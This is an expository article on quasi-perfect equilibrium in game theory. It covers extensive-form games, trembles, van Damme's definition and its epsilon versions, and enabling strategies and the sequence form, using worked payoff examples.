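# Quasi-perfect equilibrium: definition, existence, and projection to Nash equilibria of the reduced game

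## Game trees, strategies and moves that are never reached

Quasi-perfect equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Eric van Damme introduced it in 1984 for games in which players move in sequence. It is a refinement of Nash equilibrium, so every quasi-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria don't qualify. Roughly, each player must make the best choices available when the other players occasionally make mistakes, while assuming they will make no later mistakes of their own.

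Quasi-perfect equilibrium repairs a defect of Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium can include almost any plan for situations that never come up, and sometimes it would fail without those plans.

### Trees and information sets

An extensive-form game is a game drawn as a tree, with play beginning at the root. Each node belongs to one player, or to chance with fixed probabilities. Each branch leaving a node is an action, and each endpoint gives every player a payoff, a number the player wants to maximize on average. In a small example from *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2006), player R chooses T or B. Player C sees this choice, then chooses a or b after T, or c or d after B.

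| Path | R's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| T, then a | 1 | 2 |
| T, then b | 0 | 1 |
| B, then c | 2 | 1 |
| B, then d | 0 | 0 |

C knows everything that has happened, but in many games the player who moves does not. An information set is a set of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. If R chose in secret, C's two nodes would form a single information set. C would then need the same available actions at both nodes, because any difference would reveal R's choice.

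A game has perfect recall if no player forgets what they once knew or did. In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) formalize this by requiring that all paths from the root to a given information set of a player pass through the same earlier information sets of that player, with the same choices at each. Two nodes in one information set can then differ only in the earlier moves of chance or the other players. The theory of quasi-perfect equilibrium assumes a finite tree with perfect recall.

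### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A pure strategy is a complete plan, with one action for every information set the player has. C has four of them: (a,c), (a,d), (b,c) and (b,d), where the first letter answers T and the second answers B. A plan covers even those information sets that the player's own earlier choices rule out. (This looks like pedantry, but it matters later.)

A player can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player draws a complete plan from a probability distribution before the game starts and then follows that plan. With a behaviour strategy, the player makes a separate draw at each information set, from a probability distribution over the actions there. A mixed strategy is completely mixed if every plan has positive probability, and a behaviour strategy is completely mixed if every action at every information set has positive probability.

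Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall the choice between them makes no difference to payoffs. For every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that produces the same probabilities over endpoints, whatever the other players do, and the same holds in the other direction. The translation from mixed to behaviour strategies is just conditional probability. Say that a plan allows an information set $h$ if it contains all of the player's own actions needed to get there. Then the probability of action $a$ at $h$ is

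$$\beta(a\mid h)=\frac{\text{total probability of plans that allow } h \text{ and choose } a \text{ there}}{\text{total probability of plans that allow } h}.$$

In an example from Hillas and Kohlberg, a player first picks T or B. After T the player later has three options, including L and R, and after B the player has four, named W, X, Y and Z. The mixed strategy puts probability 0.1 on the plan TLW, 0.1 on TRY, 0.5 on BLZ, 0.1 on BLW and 0.2 on BRX. T therefore has probability 0.2. After T, the player is equally likely to choose L or R. After B, the probabilities are 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for W, 0.25 for X and 0.625 for Z. The behaviour strategy with these numbers loses some correlation, since the mixed strategy uses Z only in a plan that also contains L. But no play of the game passes through both L and Z, so the lost correlation doesn't affect where play ends.

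This argument requires perfect recall. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets which, and then chooses left or right again. A mixed strategy that plays left both times or right both times, with equal chances, never produces a mismatch. A behaviour strategy chooses left with probability $p$ the first time and, independently, with probability $q$ the second time. It avoids mismatches only if $p(1-q)$ and $(1-p)q$ are both zero. Then $p=q=0$ or $p=q=1$, so the player must make the same pair of choices every time.

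Even under perfect recall, the formula gives zero divided by zero at $h$ if every plan with positive probability avoids $h$. The behaviour strategy can then prescribe anything there. Kuhn's theorem still holds, because the player's choice at $h$ does not affect the probabilities of the endpoints. But a mixed strategy can leave unspecified exactly the moves that matter for quasi-perfection.

### The normal form and its two reductions

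The normal form of a game is the table of payoffs for every combination of pure strategies. For the game between R and C it looks like this, with R's payoff first in each cell:

| | (a,c) | (a,d) | (b,c) | (b,d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The table omits the order of moves and treats R and C as if they chose their strategies at the same time, without seeing each other's choice.

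Tables built from trees often contain repeats. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, give a short example in which player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can stop or continue, then player 1 decides once more. Player 1 has four plans. Two of them begin by stopping at once, and they differ only in what player 1 would have done at a node that stopping has put out of reach, so their rows in the table are identical. Merging them leaves three plans. The table that remains after merging all such duplicates is the reduced normal form in the pure-strategy sense. (Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, uses the name "semi-reduced normal form" for a close relative, in which two plans merge only if they lead to the same endpoints against every strategy of the opponents. Merging by payoffs also catches plans that lead to different endpoints and happen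 to pay the same.)

A more aggressive reduction also deletes any pure strategy that is equivalent to a mixture of others. Govindan and Wilson call a pure strategy redundant if the player has some other strategy, possibly mixed, that gives every player the same expected payoff against everything the opponents might do. Hillas and Kohlberg borrow an example from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens in which player 1 has a strategy Y that hands the decision to chance. Whatever player 1 wins in this game player 2 loses, so it is enough to list player 1's payoffs. If chance is a fair coin between the consequences of T and those of M, they are:

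| Player 1's plan | Against L | Against R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 |
| **M** | 2 | −2 |
| **Y** | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 |

Y is not a copy of any other row, so it survives the deletion of duplicates. But it is the average of T and M, so a player could reproduce it by privately tossing the coin to choose between them. The mixture sense of reduction therefore removes Y. Authors use the unqualified term "reduced normal form" for both tables, which is unfortunate because some results about equilibria hold for one and fail for the other.

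### Nash equilibrium and an empty threat

Write $s_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff. A profile $s$, meaning one strategy for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$,

$$u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\;\ge\;u_i(s_i',s_{-i}).$$

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies.

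The profile (T; a,d) is a Nash equilibrium of the game between R and C. If C's plan is (a,d), R gets 1 from T and 0 from B, so T is R's best reply. If R plays T, C gets 2, the most C can get anywhere in the game, so C has no reason to change either. R stays at T only because C plans to answer B with d, which would give R 0 instead of 2. But if R actually played B, C would choose c, which gives C 1, over d, which gives C 0. R can work this out. The plan is therefore a threat that C would not carry out, because C has no way to commit to d (a contract, for example, would have to appear in the tree as a move of its own).

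The definition allows this because C's expected payoff is the probability of T times the payoff from C's answer to T, plus the probability of B times the payoff from C's answer to B. When R plays T for certain, the B term has weight zero, so every answer to B gives C the same expected payoff. R's decision, however, depends heavily on that answer. The same problem arises for a range of C's strategies. If C answers B with d with probability $q$, R expects $2(1-q)$ from B, so T remains optimal for R whenever $q$ is at least one half. Some foolish answers to unplayed moves are harmless. In (B; b,c), C would answer T foolishly, but R plays B regardless.

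One natural remedy is to rule out weakly dominated strategies. A strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the opponents might do and strictly better against something. In the table above, (a,c) weakly dominates (a,d) because they tie against T and (a,c) does better against B. It also weakly dominates (b,c). A strategy is admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it. If both players must use admissible strategies, only the sensible equilibrium (B; a,c) is left.

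That does not work in general. In a game of van Damme's, player 1 can stay out, in which case both players get 2, or enter. After entry the two players choose simultaneously, player 1 between t and b and player 2 between l and r, with these payoffs for one setting of a parameter that van Damme leaves open:

| After entry | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **t** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

After entering, player 1 does better with t whatever player 2 does. Player 2 should therefore expect t and choose l, and player 1 should enter and get 3. Yet there is also a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 stays out and player 2 would play r after entry, and both strategies in it are admissible. The strategy r is undominated only because it does well against "enter, then b", which no sensible player 1 would follow.

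Reinhard Selten's first answer, in 1965, was subgame perfection, which requires an equilibrium to induce a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the tree that begins at a single node and contains every information set it touches, so it can be treated as a separate game. Subgame perfection resolves both earlier examples, but it doesn't help when the tree lacks suitable subgames, as a simple example from Hillas and Kohlberg shows. Player 1 can end the game with T, for payoffs (2,5), or choose M or B. Player 2 then moves without knowing whether player 1 chose M or B. Choosing L yields (5,1) after M and (4,1) after B, while R yields (0,0) after either, so player 2 should choose L. But the nodes after M and B are in the same information set, so neither can start a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, and the equilibrium in which player 1 plays T because player 2 would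 respond with R is therefore subgame perfect.

### Trembles

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, conceded that the earlier definition had not removed all the difficulties with unreached parts of a game, and that in retrospect the word "perfect" had been premature. The new proposal was to make sure that no part of the game is out of reach. Suppose that at each information set $h$ the player who moves there suffers, with small probability $\varepsilon_h$, what van Damme's survey describes as "momentary insanity", and then takes each action $a$ with some positive probability $\sigma_h(a)$. A player who intends to play $a$ with probability $s_h(a)$ in fact plays it with probability

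$$(1-\varepsilon_h)\,s_h(a)+\varepsilon_h\,\sigma_h(a).$$

These small probabilities of unintended actions are called trembles. They give every action positive probability, so play reaches every information set with positive probability, provided that every chance move also has positive probability. A player's plan for any information set can therefore affect the outcome. Selten then let the trembles shrink to zero and kept the strategy profiles that are limits of equilibria of the games with trembles.

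Suppose that in (T; a,d), R intends T but plays B by accident with probability $\varepsilon > 0$. The plan (a,d) then earns C an expected $2(1-\varepsilon)$, while (a,c) earns $2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$. The difference is positive however rare the tremble, so C must plan c. The possibility of an accidental B is therefore enough to remove C's threat to play d, and R, expecting c, plays B. In Hillas and Kohlberg's game, too, any tremble away from T gives player 2 a reason to choose L, whether it leads to M or to B.

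Trembles also rule out weakly dominated strategies. If one strategy does as well as another against some of the opponents' choices and worse against the rest, its expected payoff is lower whenever all those choices have positive probability, so it cannot be a best reply. This argument compares whole strategies and assumes that the player will carry out the one they pick.

In Selten's model that assumption fails. Trembles at different information sets are independent, even when the same player moves at both, so a player who moves twice must account for the chance of slipping at their own second move. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, adapts a tree from Kohlberg and Mertens that isolates this effect. Only one player makes decisions, first choosing between Out, with a payoff of 1, and In. After In, the same player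 chooses between G, with a payoff of 1, and B, with a payoff of 0. A player who is sure of choosing G is indifferent between Out and In. If the player might slip to B with probability $q > 0$, In is worth $1-q$, so Out is strictly better no matter how small $q$ is.

Which of these calculations is right depends on what trembles represent. If they are actual slips, a careful player has good reason to allow for their own as well as other players'. Hillas and Kohlberg describe another interpretation, in which trembles represent a player's slight uncertainty about what the others will do. Players have no such uncertainty about their own plans, so on this interpretation they should allow only for other players' trembles.

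## The definition of quasi-perfect equilibrium

In *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984), van Damme built an equilibrium concept on the idea that players should allow for other people's trembles but not for their own. (Proper equilibrium is Roger Myerson's refinement for payoff tables, in which costlier mistakes are vanishingly rare relative to cheaper ones. The paper's main result is that every proper equilibrium of a table induces a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree with that table.)

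Quasi-perfect equilibrium differs slightly from Selten's model. Players plan "as if they themselves were unable to make any future mistakes", in the wording of *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021).

### Optimal continuations

Let $b$ be a profile of behaviour strategies, with $b_n$ denoting player $n$'s part and $b_{-n}$ everyone else's. Suppose $b_{-n}$ is completely mixed and player $n$ has reached an information set $h$. To compare the actions at $h$, player $n$ needs a probability distribution over the nodes in $h$ and a plan for the rest of the game.

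The odds come from chance and the other players. For a node $x$ in $h$, let $q(x)$ be the product of the probabilities of all their actions on the path from the root to $x$. Then $n$ should believe that play is at $x$ with probability

$$\mu(x\mid h)=\frac{q(x)}{\sum_{y\in h}q(y)}.$$

Player $n$'s own earlier actions don't appear in this formula. Under perfect recall, they are the same on the path to every node in $h$, so their probability would cancel from the numerator and denominator.

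Player $n$ assumes that their own later play will be optimal. Let $V_h(a;b_{-n})$ be the highest expected payoff that $n$ can get from $h$ onwards by choosing $a$ there and then following any plan at later information sets. An action $a$ is optimal at $h$ against $b_{-n}$ if no other action at $h$ has a higher value, which means that $a$ begins an optimal continuation.

The definition, as Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, state it, now fits in a sentence. A profile $b$ is a quasi-perfect equilibrium if there is a sequence $b^1,b^2,\dots$ of completely mixed behaviour profiles, converging to $b$, such that for every player $n$, every information set $h$ of that player and every action $a$ at $h$,

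$$b_n(a\mid h)>0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_h(a;b^k_{-n})=\max_{a'}V_h(a';b^k_{-n})\ \text{ for all } k.$$

Here $b$ is the profile under test, and each $b^k$ is a version of it with trembles added. The equality has to hold exactly at every $k$. Optimality against $b$ alone would be too weak, because an action can tie for best against $b$ and still be worse than another action against every $b^k$, by a margin that shrinks as $k$ grows. *A Characterization of Quasi-Perfect Equilibria* (Gatti, Gilli and Marchesi) requires optimality only once the trembles are small enough, which is equivalent because one can drop the initial terms of the sequence.

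The value $V_h$ is what $n$ gets with the best possible later play. The plan $b_n$ achieves this later play because it must satisfy the same condition at the later information sets. At $n$'s last information sets, $n$ has no further moves, so the actions in $b_n$ earn the maximum there. One step earlier, $n$'s later play already attains the maximum, so $V_h(a;b^k_{-n})$ is exactly what $n$ gets from choosing $a$ and then following $b_n$. By backward induction, $b_n$ is an optimal continuation from every one of $n$'s information sets. If $b_n$ randomises, it does so only among equally good actions. A lemma in van Damme's paper covers that case, and Blume and Meier (2019) use it in the same kind of argument in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*.

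This is why Hillas (1996), in *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, can describe the concept without mentioning best continuations. At each information set, $n$'s behaviour must be optimal when $n$ follows $b$ everywhere else and the other players follow the perturbed profile. In Selten's perfect equilibrium, $n$ would also follow the perturbed profile at $n$'s other information sets.

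### Arriving by one's own mistake

A player who ignores their own trembles must still plan for information sets they can reach only by trembling. Suppose R plans to end the game at once but could instead play In. After In, C also plans to end the game, but trembles to M with probability 0.03 and to N with probability 0.01. R then moves again without knowing whether C played M or N.

R can reach this information set only by choosing In, contrary to plan. The definition still requires R to choose an action that is optimal when the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of M. These odds come from C's trembles, and they are the same whether R's slip to In had a probability of one in ten or one in a million. R also expects to make no more slips after reaching the information set.

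It is odd for a player who has just made a mistake to think this way, but the assumption isn't peculiar to quasi-perfection. Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, traces it to the habit of treating a strategy profile as the basic object of the theory. A profile contains one fixed prediction for each information set, so every player still expects everyone to follow it, even after seeing someone deviate. Van Damme calls this assumption "no strategy updating".

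Quasi-perfection requires optimal play even at information sets that the player's own strategy excludes. This matters because C may have to decide whether to give R the move, and C's decision then depends on what R would do with it. Philip Reny proposed a weaker rule that requires optimal play only at information sets the player's own strategy does not exclude. Under that rule, R could plan anything for the move after In.

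### Van Damme's example

A game of van Damme's, which Govindan and Wilson reproduced in 2006, illustrates the definition. R moves first and chooses T or B. After T, R moves again and chooses a or b. After B, C chooses c or d.

| Path | R's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| T, then R chooses a | 1 | 1 |
| T, then R chooses b | 0 | 0 |
| B, then C chooses c | 1 | 1 |
| B, then C chooses d | 0 | 0 |

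The players have the same preferences over outcomes. One of them must pick the good action, and R decides which one. Both (T,a;c) and (B,a;c) are Nash equilibria, since each gives both players 1, the highest payoff in the tree.

Now take any sequence of completely mixed profiles, and let $\delta_k>0$ be the probability that C plays d in the $k$-th of them. At R's second information set, a pays 1 and b pays 0, so R must plan a. C must plan c for the same reason. At R's first information set,

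$$V(\mathrm{T})=1,\qquad V(\mathrm{B})=1-\delta_k.$$

T is worth 1 to R when we assume that R will then play a, ignoring the chance that R plays b by mistake. B is worth 0.99 if C errs with probability 0.01, and 0.999999 if C errs once in a million times, which is still less than 1. No sequence of trembles makes B optimal, so R can't play B even as part of a mixture, and (T,a;c) is the only quasi-perfect equilibrium.

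The equilibrium (B,a;c) also fails the older test of admissibility. R's plan (T,a) does as well as (B,a) if C plays c and better if C plays d, so it weakly dominates (B,a). Govindan and Wilson point out that quasi-perfection requires this kind of admissibility from each information set onwards, not only for complete plans made at the start.

Suppose instead that R also counted the risk $r$ of slipping to b later. Then T would be worth $1-r$. With $r=0.02$ and $\delta=0.01$, R would compare 0.98 with 0.99 and hand the decision to C. With $r=0.001$ and the same $\delta$, T would be worth 0.999 and R would keep the decision. The rules of the game don't fix the ratio of $r$ to $\delta$, so suitably chosen trembles can support either equilibrium, and both are extensive-form perfect in Selten's sense.

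To play B on these grounds, R has to trust C's next move more than R's own. That might be reasonable if R expected to make mistakes in carrying out a choice. But Hillas reads the trembles in van Damme's definition as "a little strategic uncertainty" about the other players. On that reading, R may be slightly unsure whether C will choose c, but has no reason to doubt R's own choice between a and b.

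Gatti and colleagues give a milder motivation, that players may worry more about other people's trembles than about their own. That alone wouldn't justify the definition, which gives a player's own later trembles no weight, and Blume and Meier think that this goes too far. Interpreting the trembles as strategic uncertainty does justify the definition. It also explains why R's strategy trembles in $b^k$ even though R ignores those trembles, since they represent C's doubts about R.

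### One sequence for everyone

The definition puts "there is a sequence" before "for every player and every information set", so a single sequence of perturbed profiles has to justify every action in the equilibrium. Reversing the order would let each player, or each information set, have its own sequence, which would admit equilibria that depend on differences between these sequences.

A three-player game makes the difference visible. Player 1 chooses Out, M or N. Out ends the game and pays player 1 a payoff of 1, with nothing for the others. After M or N, players 2 and 3 learn that player 1 did not choose Out, but not which of M and N it was. Each then decides whether to bet or pass, without seeing the other's decision. Passing pays 0. The bets pay as follows:

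| | After M | After N |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 bets** | 1 | −2 |
| **Player 3 bets** | −2 | 1 |

If both of them bet, player 1 gets 0. Otherwise player 1 gets 2.

The profile in which player 1 chooses Out and players 2 and 3 would both bet is a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would get 0 by deviating and the other two never move. If each player had a private sequence of trembles, the profile would also pass the test for quasi-perfect equilibrium. Player 2 could be tested against trembles in which M has probability $1/k$ and N has probability $1/k^2$, so that M is $k$ times as likely as N and betting on M is right from $k=2$ on. Player 3 could be tested against trembles with these two probabilities swapped.

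The profile does not meet the definition when players 2 and 3 must use the same sequence. Let $m_k$ and $n_k$ be the probabilities of M and N in $b^k$. Betting is optimal for player 2 only if $m_k\ge 2n_k$, and for player 3 only if $n_k\ge 2m_k$. Together these give $m_k\ge 4m_k$, which is impossible when $m_k$ is positive. No quasi-perfect equilibrium of this game has player 1 choosing Out for certain. That choice is optimal only if players 2 and 3 both bet at least half the time, and the same inequalities rule out both betting with positive probability.

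A common sequence means that players 2 and 3 have the same doubts about player 1. Nash equilibrium already makes a weaker version of this assumption. Van Damme's survey notes that in a Nash equilibrium different players must expect the same response even at an information set that play never reaches. Quasi-perfection also requires players to agree on the relative likelihood of events that nobody expects to happen. This is a substantive assumption, and people who have never met might well violate it.

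A quasi-perfect equilibrium needs only one suitable sequence of trembles to support it, and in many games different sequences support different quasi-perfect equilibria.

### Three versions with epsilon

Van Damme originally defined the concept by way of an approximation. An $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect profile is a completely mixed profile in which every non-optimal action has probability at most $\varepsilon$. Pimienta and Shen (2010), in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, write this as a condition on every pair of actions $a$ and $a'$ at the same information set:

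$$V_h(a;b_{-n})<V_h(a';b_{-n})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad b_n(a\mid h)\le\varepsilon.$$

A quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect profiles as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, compares payoffs in the whole game rather than only from $h$ onwards. The ranking is the same because what a player does at $h$ and later affects only the endpoints beyond $h$, and a completely mixed profile reaches $h$ with a fixed positive probability.

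The $\varepsilon$ limits how often players make a mistake, not how much payoff they lose by making it. In van Damme's example, suppose R plays T with probability 0.98 and B with 0.02, then a with 0.98 and b with 0.02, while C plays c with 0.99 and d with 0.01. This profile is $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect for $\varepsilon=0.03$. If R instead played B with probability 0.98 and T with 0.02, the profile would not be $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect for this $\varepsilon$. R would lose only 0.01 by choosing B, but B is not optimal and its probability exceeds 0.03.

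Blume and Meier also show how to separate the intention from the slips in such a profile. R would play T with probability 0.98 if R intended T for certain but slipped with probability 0.03, landing on B with probability 0.02 and on T anyway with probability 0.01. The 0.98 is the sum of the intended 0.97 and the accidental 0.01.

In their 2006 paper, Govindan and Wilson give each information set $h$ its own small positive bounds, $\underline{\varepsilon}(h) \le \overline{\varepsilon}(h)$. Every action at $h$ must have probability at least $\underline{\varepsilon}(h)$, and only actions that are optimal at $h$ may have probability above $\overline{\varepsilon}(h)$. Both bounds then go to zero. Setting the bounds separately at each information set is useful in proofs. In one of their proofs, every action at a certain information set has probability at least $\delta$, while the non-optimal actions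 at another have probability at most $\delta^2$. As $\delta$ goes to zero, mistakes at the second therefore become vanishingly rare compared with any action at the first.

They also state their version with mixed strategies. When a strategy is completely mixed, Kuhn's formula gives a definite probability for each action at $h$, and the quasi-perfect equilibrium consists of the limits of these conditional probabilities. Taking the limit of the mixed strategy first and then applying the formula can give zero divided by zero.

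Hillas changes the player's own strategy and keeps the definition of optimality. Starting from a completely mixed profile, he replaces every probability below $\varepsilon$ in $n$'s strategy with zero and rescales the rest to sum to one at each information set. The profile is $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect if every action that $n$ takes with probability greater than $\varepsilon$ is optimal given this modified strategy for $n$ and the original, trembling strategies for everyone else. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.03$, the modification removes R's slip to b, so T is worth 1, more than B's 0.99. Without it, T would be worth 0.98, less than B.

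### Why the versions agree

If a sequence $b^k$ satisfies the limit definition for $b$, then each $b^k$ is $\varepsilon_k$-quasi-perfect in van Damme's sense, where $\varepsilon_k$ is the largest probability that $b^k$ gives to any action that $b$ never uses, or $1/k$ if $b$ uses every action. The bound $\varepsilon_k$ goes to zero because $b^k$ converges to $b$. Any action that is not optimal against $b^k_{-n}$ is one that $b$ never uses, so $b^k$ gives it probability at most $\varepsilon_k$.

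Conversely, suppose that $\varepsilon_k$-quasi-perfect profiles $b^k$ converge to $b$ while $\varepsilon_k$ goes to zero. If $b$ gives an action positive probability, then from some point in the sequence on, $b^k$ gives it probability greater than $\varepsilon_k$, so the action must be optimal against $b^k_{-n}$. The tree has finitely many actions, so one starting point works for all of them, and the sequence from that point on satisfies the limit definition.

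The version with two bounds takes less work. Given an $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect profile, we can use $\varepsilon$ as the upper bound everywhere. For the lower bound at $h$, we can take the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and the smallest probability of any action there. This is positive because the profile is completely mixed, so van Damme's definition already implies a lower bound. In the other direction, the largest of the upper bounds can serve as the single $\varepsilon$.

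Backward induction on each player's information sets shows that Hillas's test agrees with van Damme's when $\varepsilon$ is small enough that some action always survives the cleaning. At a player's last information sets there are no later actions to clean up, so the two tests are the same. One step earlier, the cleaned-up strategy uses only optimal actions at later information sets, so it earns the best continuation payoff. An action followed by the cleaned-up strategy therefore has value exactly $V_h(a;b_{-n})$, and the two tests agree again. Repeating this argument extends the agreement back to the player's first move.

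The wording of this last argument needs a small correction. Hillas sets to zero the probabilities "less than" $\varepsilon$, which leaves a tremble of exactly $\varepsilon$ in place. In van Damme's example, suppose R plays T with probability $\varepsilon$ and b with probability $\varepsilon$, and C plays d with probability $\varepsilon/2$. Taken literally, the cleaning removes nothing, so T yields $1-\varepsilon$, B yields $1-\varepsilon/2$, and (B,a;c) is wrongly allowed as the limit. Setting to zero every probability of at most $\varepsilon$ fixes this. Hillas clearly intends this rule, since the same paper states that quasi-perfect equilibria are always admissible.

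## Enabling strategies and epsilon-best replies

The set of behaviour strategies is compact, but a player's payoff is not linear in them. In van Damme's example, suppose C is certain to play c. R gets 1 by playing T and then a. R also gets 1 by playing B, even if R's strategy chooses b at the later move, which B prevents R from reaching. Averaging these two strategies at each information set gives a strategy that plays T with probability 1/2 and, after T, plays b with probability 1/2. It reaches T followed by b, which pays 0, with probability 1/4, so its expected payoff is only 0.75, although both original strategies pay 1.

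Mixed strategies don't have this problem, since a fair coin toss between two complete plans yields the average of their payoffs. But a player can have a huge number of complete plans, many of which differ only in ways that never affect the outcome. Govindan and Wilson therefore use a third description, the enabling strategy, which is compact and keeps payoffs linear.

### Last actions

An action of player $n$ is a last action if there is some path through the tree on which $n$ never moves again after taking it. Write $L_n$ for the set of $n$'s last actions. For each $a$ in $L_n$, let $S_n(a)$ be the set of $n$'s pure strategies that choose $a$ and also choose every earlier action of $n$'s on the way to $a$. A mixed strategy $\sigma_n$ then gives $a$ the number

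$$\pi_{n,a}(\sigma_n)=\sum_{s\in S_n(a)}\sigma_n(s).$$

The enabling strategy lists, for each of $n$'s last actions $a$, the probability that $n$'s strategy permits $a$, meaning that $n$ would reach and take $a$ if chance and the other players made all the necessary moves. The map $\pi_n$ from mixed strategies to enabling strategies is linear because each coordinate is a sum of probabilities. Its image $P_n$, the set of all of $n$'s enabling strategies, is therefore a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, whose corners are images of pure strategies.

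For an endpoint $z$, let $p_0(z)$ be the product of the chance probabilities on the path to $z$, and let $a_m(z)$ be player $m$'s last action on that path. If the players use the enabling strategies $p=(p_1,\dots,p_N)$, then player $n$ expects

$$u_n(p)=\sum_{z} p_0(z)\Big(\prod_{m}p_m(a_m(z))\Big)u_n(z),$$

where a player who never moves on the path to $z$ contributes a factor of 1. One factor per player is enough because the probability of a last action already accounts for that player's earlier actions. With behaviour strategies, the path through T and a would need R's probability of T times R's probability of a, and this product is what made the average above go wrong. Here each player has at most one factor in each term, so the payoff is linear in any one player's enabling strategy while the others' stay fixed.

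### A triangle, a square and a pyramid

In van Damme's example, R's last actions are a, b and B. T isn't one, since R always moves again after it. R has four pure strategies, and $\pi_R$ sends them to three points:

| R's pure strategy | $p_a$ | $p_b$ | $p_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(T,a)** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **(T,b)** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **(B,a)** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **(B,b)** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

So $P_R$ is the triangle of non-negative vectors with $p_a+p_b+p_B=1$. The plans (B,a) and (B,b) coincide because they differ only at a move that cannot be reached after B. The problematic average from earlier is now the midpoint between (T,a) and B, the vector $(1/2,0,1/2)$, and its payoff against c is 1, the correct value.

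The polytope need not be a triangle or one of its higher-dimensional relatives. In the first game of this report, C sees whether R chose T or B, and answers T with a or b and B with c or d. All four of C's actions are last actions, and the enabling strategies are the non-negative vectors satisfying

$$p_a+p_b=1,\qquad p_c+p_d=1.$$

Two numbers, $p_a$ and $p_c$, determine the rest, and each can be anything from 0 to 1, so $P_C$ is a square with the four pure strategies at its corners. C's mixed strategies form a tetrahedron, which has one more dimension, so $\pi_C$ must lose some information. The lost information is the correlation between C's two answers, which behaviour strategies also discard. For example, an even mixture of (a,c) and (b,d) and an even mixture of (a,d) and (b,c) both map to the centre of the square.

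*Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2026) gives a tree in which both effects occur. Player 1 chooses In or Exit, and player 2 chooses l or r without seeing which. If player 1 chose Exit, the game then ends. After In, player 1 sees player 2's choice and answers l with $L_1$ or $R_1$, or r with $L_2$ or $R_2$. Player 1's polytope is a pyramid. Its base is the square of answers when player 1 plays In with certainty, and the square shrinks to a point as the probability of Exit rises to 1. The eight pure strategies map to five corners, because the four that begin with Exit all map to the apex.

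A point inside the pyramid generally represents many mixed strategies. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for $L_1$, 0.2 for $L_2$ and 0.3 for Exit. Then In has probability 0.7, $R_1$ has 0.6 and $R_2$ has 0.5. The plan "In, $L_1$, $L_2$" can have any probability $w$ between 0 and 0.1. The probabilities of the other plans that start with In are then $0.1-w$ for "In, $L_1$, $R_2$", $0.2-w$ for "In, $R_1$, $L_2$" and $0.4+w$ for "In, $R_1$, $R_2$".

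The shape of $P_n$ depends on the tree, not on the payoffs. Two mixed strategies have the same image exactly when they lead to the same endpoints with the same probabilities, whatever chance and the other players do. If a and b had the same payoffs in van Damme's example, (T,a) and (T,b) would be equivalent in the payoff-based sense used in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Pahl and Pimienta, 2025), but they would still be different corners of R's triangle.

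### The sequence form

Computer scientists and game theorists who compute equilibria know a close relative of this construction as the sequence form. Hou and colleagues trace it to work by Romanovskii in 1962, by Koller and Megiddo in 1992 and by Bernhard von Stengel in 1996. A sequence is the list of a player's own actions along some path, starting with the empty list. A realization plan $\gamma$ gives every sequence a weight, which is the probability that the player's strategy permits all the actions in it. Write $\gamma(h)$ for the weight of the sequence leading to the information set $h$, and $\gamma(h,a)$ for the weight after adding action $a$. The weights must be non-negative, the empty sequence has weight 1, and at every information set

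$$\sum_{a}\gamma(h,a)=\gamma(h).$$

In van Damme's example, R's enabling strategy has three coordinates, which are the weights of "T then a", "T then b" and "B". The weight of "T" alone is $p_a+p_b$. An enabling strategy thus keeps only the weights of the sequences that end in last actions, and the others follow from the equations. Pahl (2023), in *Polytope-Form Games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-Form Games*, calls the two constructions "essentially equivalent".

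A player who answers one of 20 observable moves, with two possible replies to each, has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 plans but only 40 last actions. The polytope has over a million corners, but 20 equations and 40 non-negativity conditions describe it completely. Pahl notes that even in the reduced normal form, the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of endpoints, while the size of the sequence form grows only linearly.

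### What an enabling strategy leaves out

If R plays B for certain, R's enabling strategy is $(0,0,1)$ whether R would have chosen a or b after T. An enabling strategy contains no information about behaviour at information sets that the player's own choices exclude. This behaviour doesn't affect whether a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium, but quasi-perfect equilibrium places conditions on it too.

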